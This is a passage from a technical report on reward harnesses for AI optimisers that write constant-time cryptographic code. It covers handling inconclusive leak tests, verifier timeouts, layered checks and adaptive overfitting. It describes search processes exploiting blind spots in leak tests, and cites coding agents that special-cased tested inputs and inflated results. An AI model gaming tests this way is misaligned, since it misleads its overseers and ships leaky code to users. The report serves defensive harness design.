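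Counting inconclusive results as passes gives the leaky candidate the highest reward. Counting them as failures removes the incentive to leak, but it also takes away most of the second candidate's reward, even though nothing is wrong with that candidate. This is especially unfair when a clean function has become too fast for the timer, since the optimiser is meant to produce fast code. The harness can fix that case by timing many calls together.

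A milder option is to give a candidate with an inconclusive test result the reward the unchanged program would earn. A careful user would likewise keep the old version until someone had checked the new one.

The harness can also collect more measurements. tacet reports why a result was inconclusive, which helps to decide whether this is worthwhile. If reaching an answer would take too long, tacet estimates the time and number of measurements needed. If tacet raised the threshold because of noise, it indicates whether more data could bring the threshold back down. If conditions changed during the test, the harness should start again.

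Extra measurements take time, and checking an ordinary significance test after every batch gives leak-free code more chances to fail. Ten checks at α = 0.01 could wrongly flag up to 10% of leak-free programs, so the harness should divide α among the planned checks.

### Leaving a candidate out of the update

In the table, leaving inconclusive results out of training gives the two clean candidates almost the same reward, so the optimiser has little incentive to write code that can be measured.

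*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with replies cut off at a length limit. The researchers used PPO, a training method in which a second network, the critic, predicts the average reward, and the model learns from how far each reply's reward is above or below that prediction. When they left the cut-off replies out of both networks' training, the average reward for finished replies rose, but the share of replies that were cut off approached 100%.

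Their derivation explains why. In terms of a leak test, let P be the probability of a conclusive result, R the average reward for conclusive candidates and V the critic's prediction. The average update is then

P∇R + (R − V)∇P

where ∇ is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest. The first term improves conclusive candidates and the second makes conclusive results more common. If the critic learns only from conclusive candidates, V equals R and the second term disappears. If it also learns from inconclusive ones, with a reward of 0, V is lower than R and the second term pushes the model towards code that can be measured.

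Zhou and colleagues therefore trained the critic on the cut-off replies but left them out of the model's own update. This worked best of the three options they compared, although the reward still dropped sharply once. Training both networks on all the replies led to repeated collapses. A training method without a critic could do the equivalent by counting inconclusive candidates as 0 in the group's average but not training on them directly. The analogy is imperfect, because a model largely controls the length of its replies but only partly controls how noisy its code's timings are.

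Leaving out many candidates can also stop training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which most replies reached the length limit. Discarding them left too few to compare, and the reward stopped improving. Raising the limit solved this. With groups of eight candidates and 80% inconclusive results, about half of the groups would have at most one candidate left, and so nothing to compare. The equivalent solution here is a better test that gives fewer inconclusive results.

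### When a verifier runs out of time

Verifier timeouts raise the same question, but an optimiser has more control over them because the structure of its code largely determines whether a proof finishes. If a timeout counted as a pass, the optimiser could earn reward by writing code too complicated to analyse.

Counting timeouts as failures is safer, but it can reject a lot of leak-free code. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, a harness that used ct-verif with this rule would have rejected 19% of the programs that CT-Prover proved constant-time.

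A harness can measure its own error rate by rerunning a sample of the timed-out candidates with a much longer limit. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes ESPO, a method with a different kind of stopping rule, which ends unpromising attempts early and treats them as failures. The paper reports a 2.7% rate of stopping attempts that would have succeeded.

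More time may not help a verifier that cannot find a loop invariant, so a different verifier may be a better choice. If the first verifier confirmed a leak before it ran out of time, the harness can reject the candidate without a complete analysis.

### A layered design

A harness can combine these tools by running fast checks on every candidate and slow ones on only a few. Suppose an optimiser submits 10,000 versions of a function that takes 100 microseconds, and all produce correct output but 1,000 leak. Of these, 900 have a secret-dependent branch or address that a taint check can detect. The other 100 have leaks that it misses, such as a variable-time instruction or a branch that the compiler adds later.

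People first fix the secrecy labels, input classes and build settings, and the optimiser cannot change them. The harness then works as follows:

1. **Taint check.** It checks every candidate and gives no reward if it finds a secret-dependent branch or address. In Zhang and Barthe's test on Kyber, CT-LLVM took about 0.13 seconds per function and failed to clear 27% of the functions it analysed. The example assumes that it rejects the same share of clean candidates.
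2. **Timing test.** It runs SILENT on the remaining candidates, using the same binary that it times for speed. It gives no reward if SILENT reports a leak.
3. **Speed reward.** It rewards the candidates that pass for their speed, up to twice the reward of ordinary clean code. Inconclusive candidates get the reward of the unchanged program.
4. **Verifier.** It sends the 20 fastest candidates to a sound verifier that analyses binaries, with a limit of 30 minutes each. Nobody uses a candidate that the verifier has not cleared.

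The harness uses the formula of Dunsche and colleagues to set the sample size for the timing test. To detect a 20-cycle leak 90% of the time, with Δ = 5 cycles, α = 0.01 and a noise level of 164 cycles, the formula gives about 1,560 measurements per class. Such estimates were too low in the KyberSlash experiment, so the harness takes three times as many, or about 4,700 per class. With two classes and 100 microseconds per run, each test takes 0.94 seconds.

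| Stage | Candidates tested | Total time | Clean candidates left | Leaky candidates left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taint check | 10,000 | 22 minutes | 6,585 | 100 |
| Timing test | 6,685 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 6,519 | 10 |
| Verifier | 20 | Up to 10 hours | At least 10 of the 20 | 0, for leaks in its leakage model |

The times are for one machine. Running the verifier for up to 30 minutes on each of the 10,000 candidates could take 208 days. The taint checks and the verifier can run in parallel on other machines, but the timing tests need a quiet machine.

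The last row counts clean candidates before the verifier rejects any of them by mistake. After the timing test, 10 of 6,529 candidates are leaky, or about 0.15%. But if leaky code is faster, all 10 could be among the 20 finalists. Choosing the fastest candidates can therefore raise the leak rate from 0.15% to 50%, so the finalists need a stricter check than the rest.

A person also has to review some of the verifier's reports. If the verifier is SCOUT-CT, the tool by Maier and colleagues, a person could inspect its unconfirmed reports for 20 finalists, but not for thousands of candidates.

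The cap on the speed reward keeps the average reward for leaky code below that for clean code during training. If the timing test catches 90% of the leaks that reach it, a leaky candidate gets at most 0.2 on average at that stage, compared with 0.99 for clean code. At a detection rate of 69%, as in one of the KyberSlash tests, it would still get only 0.62. Without the cap, a leak that made the reward 16 times larger would average 1.6 even at 90% detection.

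The verifier has little effect on training because it checks so few candidates. If the harness also sent it a random 1% of those that pass the timing test and subtracted reward for any leak it found, the rare, large penalties would make the reward very noisy. Even if the timing test missed every leak of this kind, a leak that adds 0.3 to the reward would need a penalty above 30 to outweigh that gain on average. It is more practical to use the verifier's findings to improve the faster tests. For example, if it finds a leak that depends on leading zeros in a key, people can add an input class with such keys to the timing test.

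## How an optimiser's search can overfit a leak test

Researchers measure a leak test's error rates on programs they chose before running it. An optimiser keeps or discards candidates according to the test's result, so the leaky candidates that survive are the ones the test missed. Later candidates are variants of these survivors, so the measured error rates do not apply to them, however carefully the researchers measured them.

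### Leaks that pass by chance

With 500,000 measurements per class, RTLF missed 2.5% of the planted leaks that slowed one class by 1%. If an optimiser submits 100 independent candidates with such a leak, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

The probability that at least one leaky candidate passes the test is already above 50% after 28 candidates. If the leak makes the code faster, a search that keeps its fastest passing candidate will build on the leaky one.

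Fresh retests stop nearly all leaky candidates that pass the first test by chance. A leaky candidate passes the first test and two independent retests with probability 0.025³, or 1 in 64,000. The probability that any of the 100 leaky candidates passes all three is about 0.16%. With 10,000 leaky candidates it is about 14%, so a long search needs a stricter test. Each retest also rejects some clean code.

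Chance affects the speed measurement too. In an experiment that Ye and colleagues cite, pairs of identical programs showed an average apparent speedup of 1.12. A candidate picked from thousands will usually look faster than it is, so the harness should time the finalists again as well.

### Leaks that pass every time

Retesting catches a leak only if the test can detect it. Suppose 1,000 candidates leak. The test cannot detect the leaks in ten of them, and each of the other 990 has a 2.5% chance of passing. About 35 candidates pass, the ten and about 25 others. Two retests will almost certainly reject the 25 but will still pass the ten.

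The problem grows if the search continues. The table applies if the harness tests each candidate once and each round's leaky candidates are variants of the ones that passed, with the same kind of leak.

| Round | Share of leaky candidates with an undetectable leak | Share of leaky candidates that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 29% | 31% |
| 3 | 94% | 94% |

The missed-leak rate rises from 3.5% to 94% in two rounds, although the test has not changed. The starting rates are invented, but the tools' developers describe several real gaps that could have this effect.

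A timing test can miss a leak because it runs only a limited number of inputs. Dunsche and colleagues leave it to the user to choose inputs likely to reveal a leak. Repeating their test with the same messages would not have revealed the OpenSSL vulnerability that depends on leading zero bytes. Random messages would hardly help, since the chance that one begins with eight zero bytes is 1 in 2⁶⁴, but an attacker can send such messages on purpose.

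The statistical test can also miss leaks. Mona ignores timing differences below 1%, so the chance that it misses a smaller leak approaches 100% as the number of measurements grows. RTLF cannot detect a change that leaves all nine deciles of the timings the same, and comparing more quantiles would make each comparison less sensitive.

*SILENT* (Dunsche et al.) also lists dudect as unable to detect a difference in spread between two classes with the same mean. This is doubtful, because one of dudect's 102 tests compares the variances.

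SILENT deliberately ignores leaks smaller than the negligible-leak threshold, Δ, so the reward doesn't discourage them, and they can add up. If a harness tests ten functions separately with Δ at 20 cycles, each could leak 15 cycles and still pass, and a program that calls all ten could leak 150 cycles. The harness should therefore test the complete operation as well as its parts.

No statistic removes the problem entirely because, as Dunsche and colleagues point out, a test with any finite number of measurements will usually miss a small enough timing difference.

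### Selection and deliberate special-casing

A search can exploit these gaps without any information about the test. Random mutation would also exploit them if the harness kept the fastest variants that passed.

The Lean translations by Ye and colleagues show that a program can do much better on the tests used to develop it than on hidden tests, without any sign of cheating. AI agents repaired the translation of 7zip, a file-compression program, whenever it failed one of a growing set of tests. The final version passed 541 of these 579 tests (93%), but only 554 of 883 hidden ones (63%). Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to behaviour the agents had not yet covered. The hidden tests came from a separate benchmark and may also have been harder.

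A language model can also write code specifically for the tests. Ye and colleagues cite *ImpossibleBench* (2026), in which coding agents wrote special cases for the tested inputs. In another project they cite, an apparent sixfold improvement came from regenerating the test values instead of storing them. They also cite an audit of GPU kernels accepted by an optimisation harness, which found that 39.5% of them were incorrect. That figure does not separate special-casing from ordinary mistakes.

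These examples concern tests of output and speed, so they don't show that a model has recognised a timing-leak test. But they make it unsafe to assume that a model will treat a leak test's inputs like any others.

The two problems need different precautions because a model can use anything it can read, such as the harness's source code or a file of test inputs, whereas a blind search responds only to the reward. The harness should therefore keep such files out of the optimiser's reach and test candidates under the conditions in which people will use them. A person or program other than the optimiser should also check the final candidates for code that treats particular inputs specially. In the translation project, a separate program checked each port for hard-coded answers before running the hidden tests once.

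### What adaptive data analysis can repair

Data analysts face a similar problem when they hold back some data to check their conclusions. If they keep using the held-back data to decide what to try next, their conclusions start to fit its quirks. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of competitions run by the company Kaggle. Participants submit models repeatedly and receive a score on a fixed test set each time. When Kaggle later scores the models on unused data, the results often show significant overfitting to the first test set.

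The textbook remedy for overfitting is to collect fresh data for every new question. This is difficult for most analysts, but a leak harness can generate new random inputs and take new timings for each candidate. Input classes that people design by hand, such as messages with leading zeros, are harder to refresh.

If a harness does reuse inputs, the damage depends on how much the optimiser learns from each answer. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a simple limit. Suppose the check has a probability β of giving a misleading result for any analysis chosen in advance. Feedback of k bits can take at most 2ᵏ different forms, and can therefore lead to at most 2ᵏ different next analyses. The probability that the check is misleading for the one actually chosen is then at most

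2ᵏ × β

In a leak test, the candidate corresponds to the analysis. With β = 0.025, this limit exceeds 1 after six yes-or-no verdicts, so it guarantees nothing. With β at one in a billion, the limit is about 0.001 after 20 verdicts but exceeds 1 after 30. These are worst cases, and an ordinary search would probably overfit much less.

Verdicts reveal less information if nearly all of them are the same. A series of 1,000 verdicts with at most three exceptions has about 167 million possible forms, so it can be encoded in about 27 bits instead of 1,000. SparseValidate, one of the two methods that Dwork and colleagues propose, relies on this effect. It would work better for an optimiser that rarely produces leaks than for one that often does.

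Their other method, Thresholdout, uses two data sets. The analyst can examine the first freely but can query the second only through an algorithm. If the result on the first set also holds on the second, the algorithm confirms this and reveals nothing else. If not, it returns a value with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the second set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often.

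A harness could copy this arrangement by giving the optimiser detailed leak reports for an open set of inputs and only a verdict for a closed set. But Thresholdout's guarantee assumes independent samples, and timings from a real machine are often correlated.

Dwork and colleagues show that if an analyst asks m questions in r rounds, choosing new ones only between rounds, the amount of data needed grows with r log m. For 10,000 candidates in 20 rounds, r log m is about 184. If every question used separate data, the amount would grow with m, which is 10,000. A harness that reuses inputs should therefore return verdicts in large batches.

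All these guarantees apply only to the distribution that the inputs came from. They can show that a candidate's result on the closed set is typical of its results on other inputs generated in the same way. If the harness never generates messages with leading zeros, the guarantees don't cover how the candidate behaves on them.

### What continuous monitoring can repair

A harness that checks an ordinary significance test after every batch has to divide α among the planned checks. Some statistical tests avoid this because they remain valid under continuous monitoring. They keep a running score, E, that grows with the evidence against H₀, and if H₀ is true,

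P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 0.01, the test reports a leak once the score reaches 100. The harness can check the score after every measurement and stop at any time.

A leak test's error guarantee covers one candidate at a time. If the null hypothesis, H₀, is that there is no leak, the test limits false alarms but not missed leaks. If the harness reverses the hypotheses, so that H₀ is that the leak is at least Δ, the test limits the chance of clearing a leaky candidate. But if that limit is 2.5% per candidate, the chance that at least one of 100 independent leaky candidates passes could still be 92%.

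The harness can prevent this by dividing the error rate by the expected number of candidates. For 100 candidates, each test would have a missed-leak rate of 0.025% instead of 2.5%. Under the earlier equivalence rule for means, with a fixed sample size, clearing clean code 90% of the time would then take about twice as many measurements for 100 candidates and three times as many for 10,000. This increase is fairly small for the protection it gives against chance, but such low error rates require a good model of the noise, and timing data often has more extreme values than the normal distribution predicts.

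Each test's error rate must also hold regardless of earlier results. Dwork and colleagues explain that methods for controlling false discoveries across a sequence of tests depend on this condition, which fails when an analyst keeps reusing the same data. The condition is easier to meet if the harness draws new inputs and takes new timings after the optimiser submits the candidate. None of this helps detect a leak that the chosen inputs never trigger.

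### Hidden and changing input classes

A harness can hide its input classes and change them between tests, so that retesting can catch leaks that a fixed set of classes would always miss. Suppose the harness has 50 input classes, one of which reveals a certain leak. If it always uses the same five and they don't include that one, the leak passes every time. If it picks five at random for each test, it has a 10% chance of catching the leak each time. Retesting the surviving candidates over 20 rounds would then catch the leak about 88% of the time, assuming the right class always reveals it.

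The main objection to changing the classes is that the harness can only pick from classes somebody has thought of. Changing them also makes the reward less consistent, since the same leaky code may pass in one round and fail in the next. An optimiser could also use the verdicts to gradually learn what the hidden classes have in common.

Testers can add classes based on past vulnerabilities and on the candidates themselves. In the translation project by Ye and colleagues, agents designed tests after reading the candidate programs. The agents' tests caught 28 of 36 faults researchers had planted in the original programs, compared with 17 for the benchmark's own tests. This was a small comparison of output tests, but it suggests that testers should read what the optimiser has written before choosing inputs for a leak test.

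A harness can also plant leaks in recent candidates and count how many the test catches. This gives a missed-leak rate for the kind of code the optimiser currently writes, which the original benchmark cannot provide. Ye and colleagues used planted faults in a similar way, after they had finished their tests. In the larger of their two audits, the tests caught 101 of 190 faults. During translation, the agents used the undetected faults to decide where to add tests. But people can only plant kinds of leak they already know about, so a high detection rate doesn't rule out other kinds.

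### Returning only a verdict

A pass/fail verdict contains much less information than a t statistic or an estimated leak size, so it gives the search less to fit. But it also gives the optimiser much less help in fixing real leaks. The open and closed input sets described above are a reasonable compromise, because the optimiser gets details from the open set and only verdicts from the closed set.

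Returning only a pass/fail verdict slows overfitting but doesn't prevent it, because the verdict still affects which candidates the optimiser keeps. The harness can't hide the verdict by setting the reward to zero when the leak test fails, because a zero reward for working code shows that the code failed the test.

### Retesting finalists on other hardware

A candidate may pass because of how one machine behaves. Dunsche and colleagues mention UMUL, a multiplication instruction whose running time varies on the ARM Cortex-M3, a small processor. Code that multiplies secret numbers could pass on a desktop computer but leak on that chip. Retesting finalists on several processors can catch such leaks and reduces the chance that a temporary condition on one machine determines the result.

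But if every machine runs the same inputs and the same statistic, the tests all share the gaps described above. More machines also mean more false alarms. Testing 20 clean finalists on three extra machines with α = 0.01 gives a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. It is also unclear how many more leaks the extra machines would catch. Dunsche and colleagues used 21 computers to study TLS libraries, but all had the same model of processor.

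### Keeping one tool out of the reward

A harness can also keep one tool out of the reward and use it to check finalists. The reward then doesn't directly favour leaks that this tool misses. Running the tool during training can also reveal overfitting. If it flags 1% of passing candidates early on and 10% later, the optimiser has probably found a kind of leak that the reward's test misses.

Checking one leak test with another works only if the two miss different leaks. In the newest version of MatrixSSL, RTLF found leaks in the code that checks RSA padding. Dunsche and colleagues ran dudect, Mona, a t-test and tlsfuzzer on the same measurements, and all four missed the leaks. Using one of these four to check another would have given false reassurance. A verifier is a better check on a timing test, because its errors do not come from noise or the choice of inputs.

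A timing test can also check a verifier. Dunsche and colleagues recommend timing the finished software after using other methods, because new attacks keep showing that assumptions about hardware are wrong.

A clean result is also stronger evidence when more finalists are tested. Finding no leaks in 20 finalists is weak evidence, as it was when Bandit found no issues in the 20 programs. If the reserved tool finds no leaks in 300 finalists, the true share of finalists with leaks it can detect is at most about 1%, at 95% confidence.

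One objection is that leaving an accurate tool out of the reward allows more leaks during training. Another is that the tool does not stay independent for long. If people change the reward and restart training whenever the tool finds a leak, its results start to influence the search. Under Dwork and colleagues' limit, ten such yes-or-no decisions could multiply the worst-case error rate by 1,024. The layered design has this problem because people use the verifier's findings to add new input classes. The last check before release would need another tool or a set of unused tests.

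### Proof on the final binary

A proof doesn't depend on chance or on the choice of input classes. Even an optimiser that knows exactly how a sound verifier works cannot get it to clear a program that leaks under the verifier's leakage model. Because compilers can add leaks, the proof has to cover the final binary.

A verifier may have bugs, and a search that submits thousands of programs is more likely to find one than ordinary programmers are. A system can also be unsound even if part of it uses formal methods. Ye and colleagues cite a system that combines a formal checker with a language model judge and wrongly accepted 33.8% of cases. A harness should not let a language model overrule a failed or unfinished proof.

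A strict checker may instead reject clean code. Ye and colleagues cite a project in which Alive2, a tool that checks whether compiler optimisations preserve a program's behaviour, accepted only 38.2% of the test programs. If a constant-time verifier were as strict, an optimiser would learn to write code that is easy to prove, which might not be the fastest clean code.

A proof can also establish the wrong property. Ye and colleagues warn that if a specification leaves out part of the intended behaviour, an agent can satisfy it while dropping that part. A missing secrecy label or a hardware leak that the leakage model omits would have this effect. People therefore need to review the labels separately, and the final binary still needs a timing test with inputs the search has not used.
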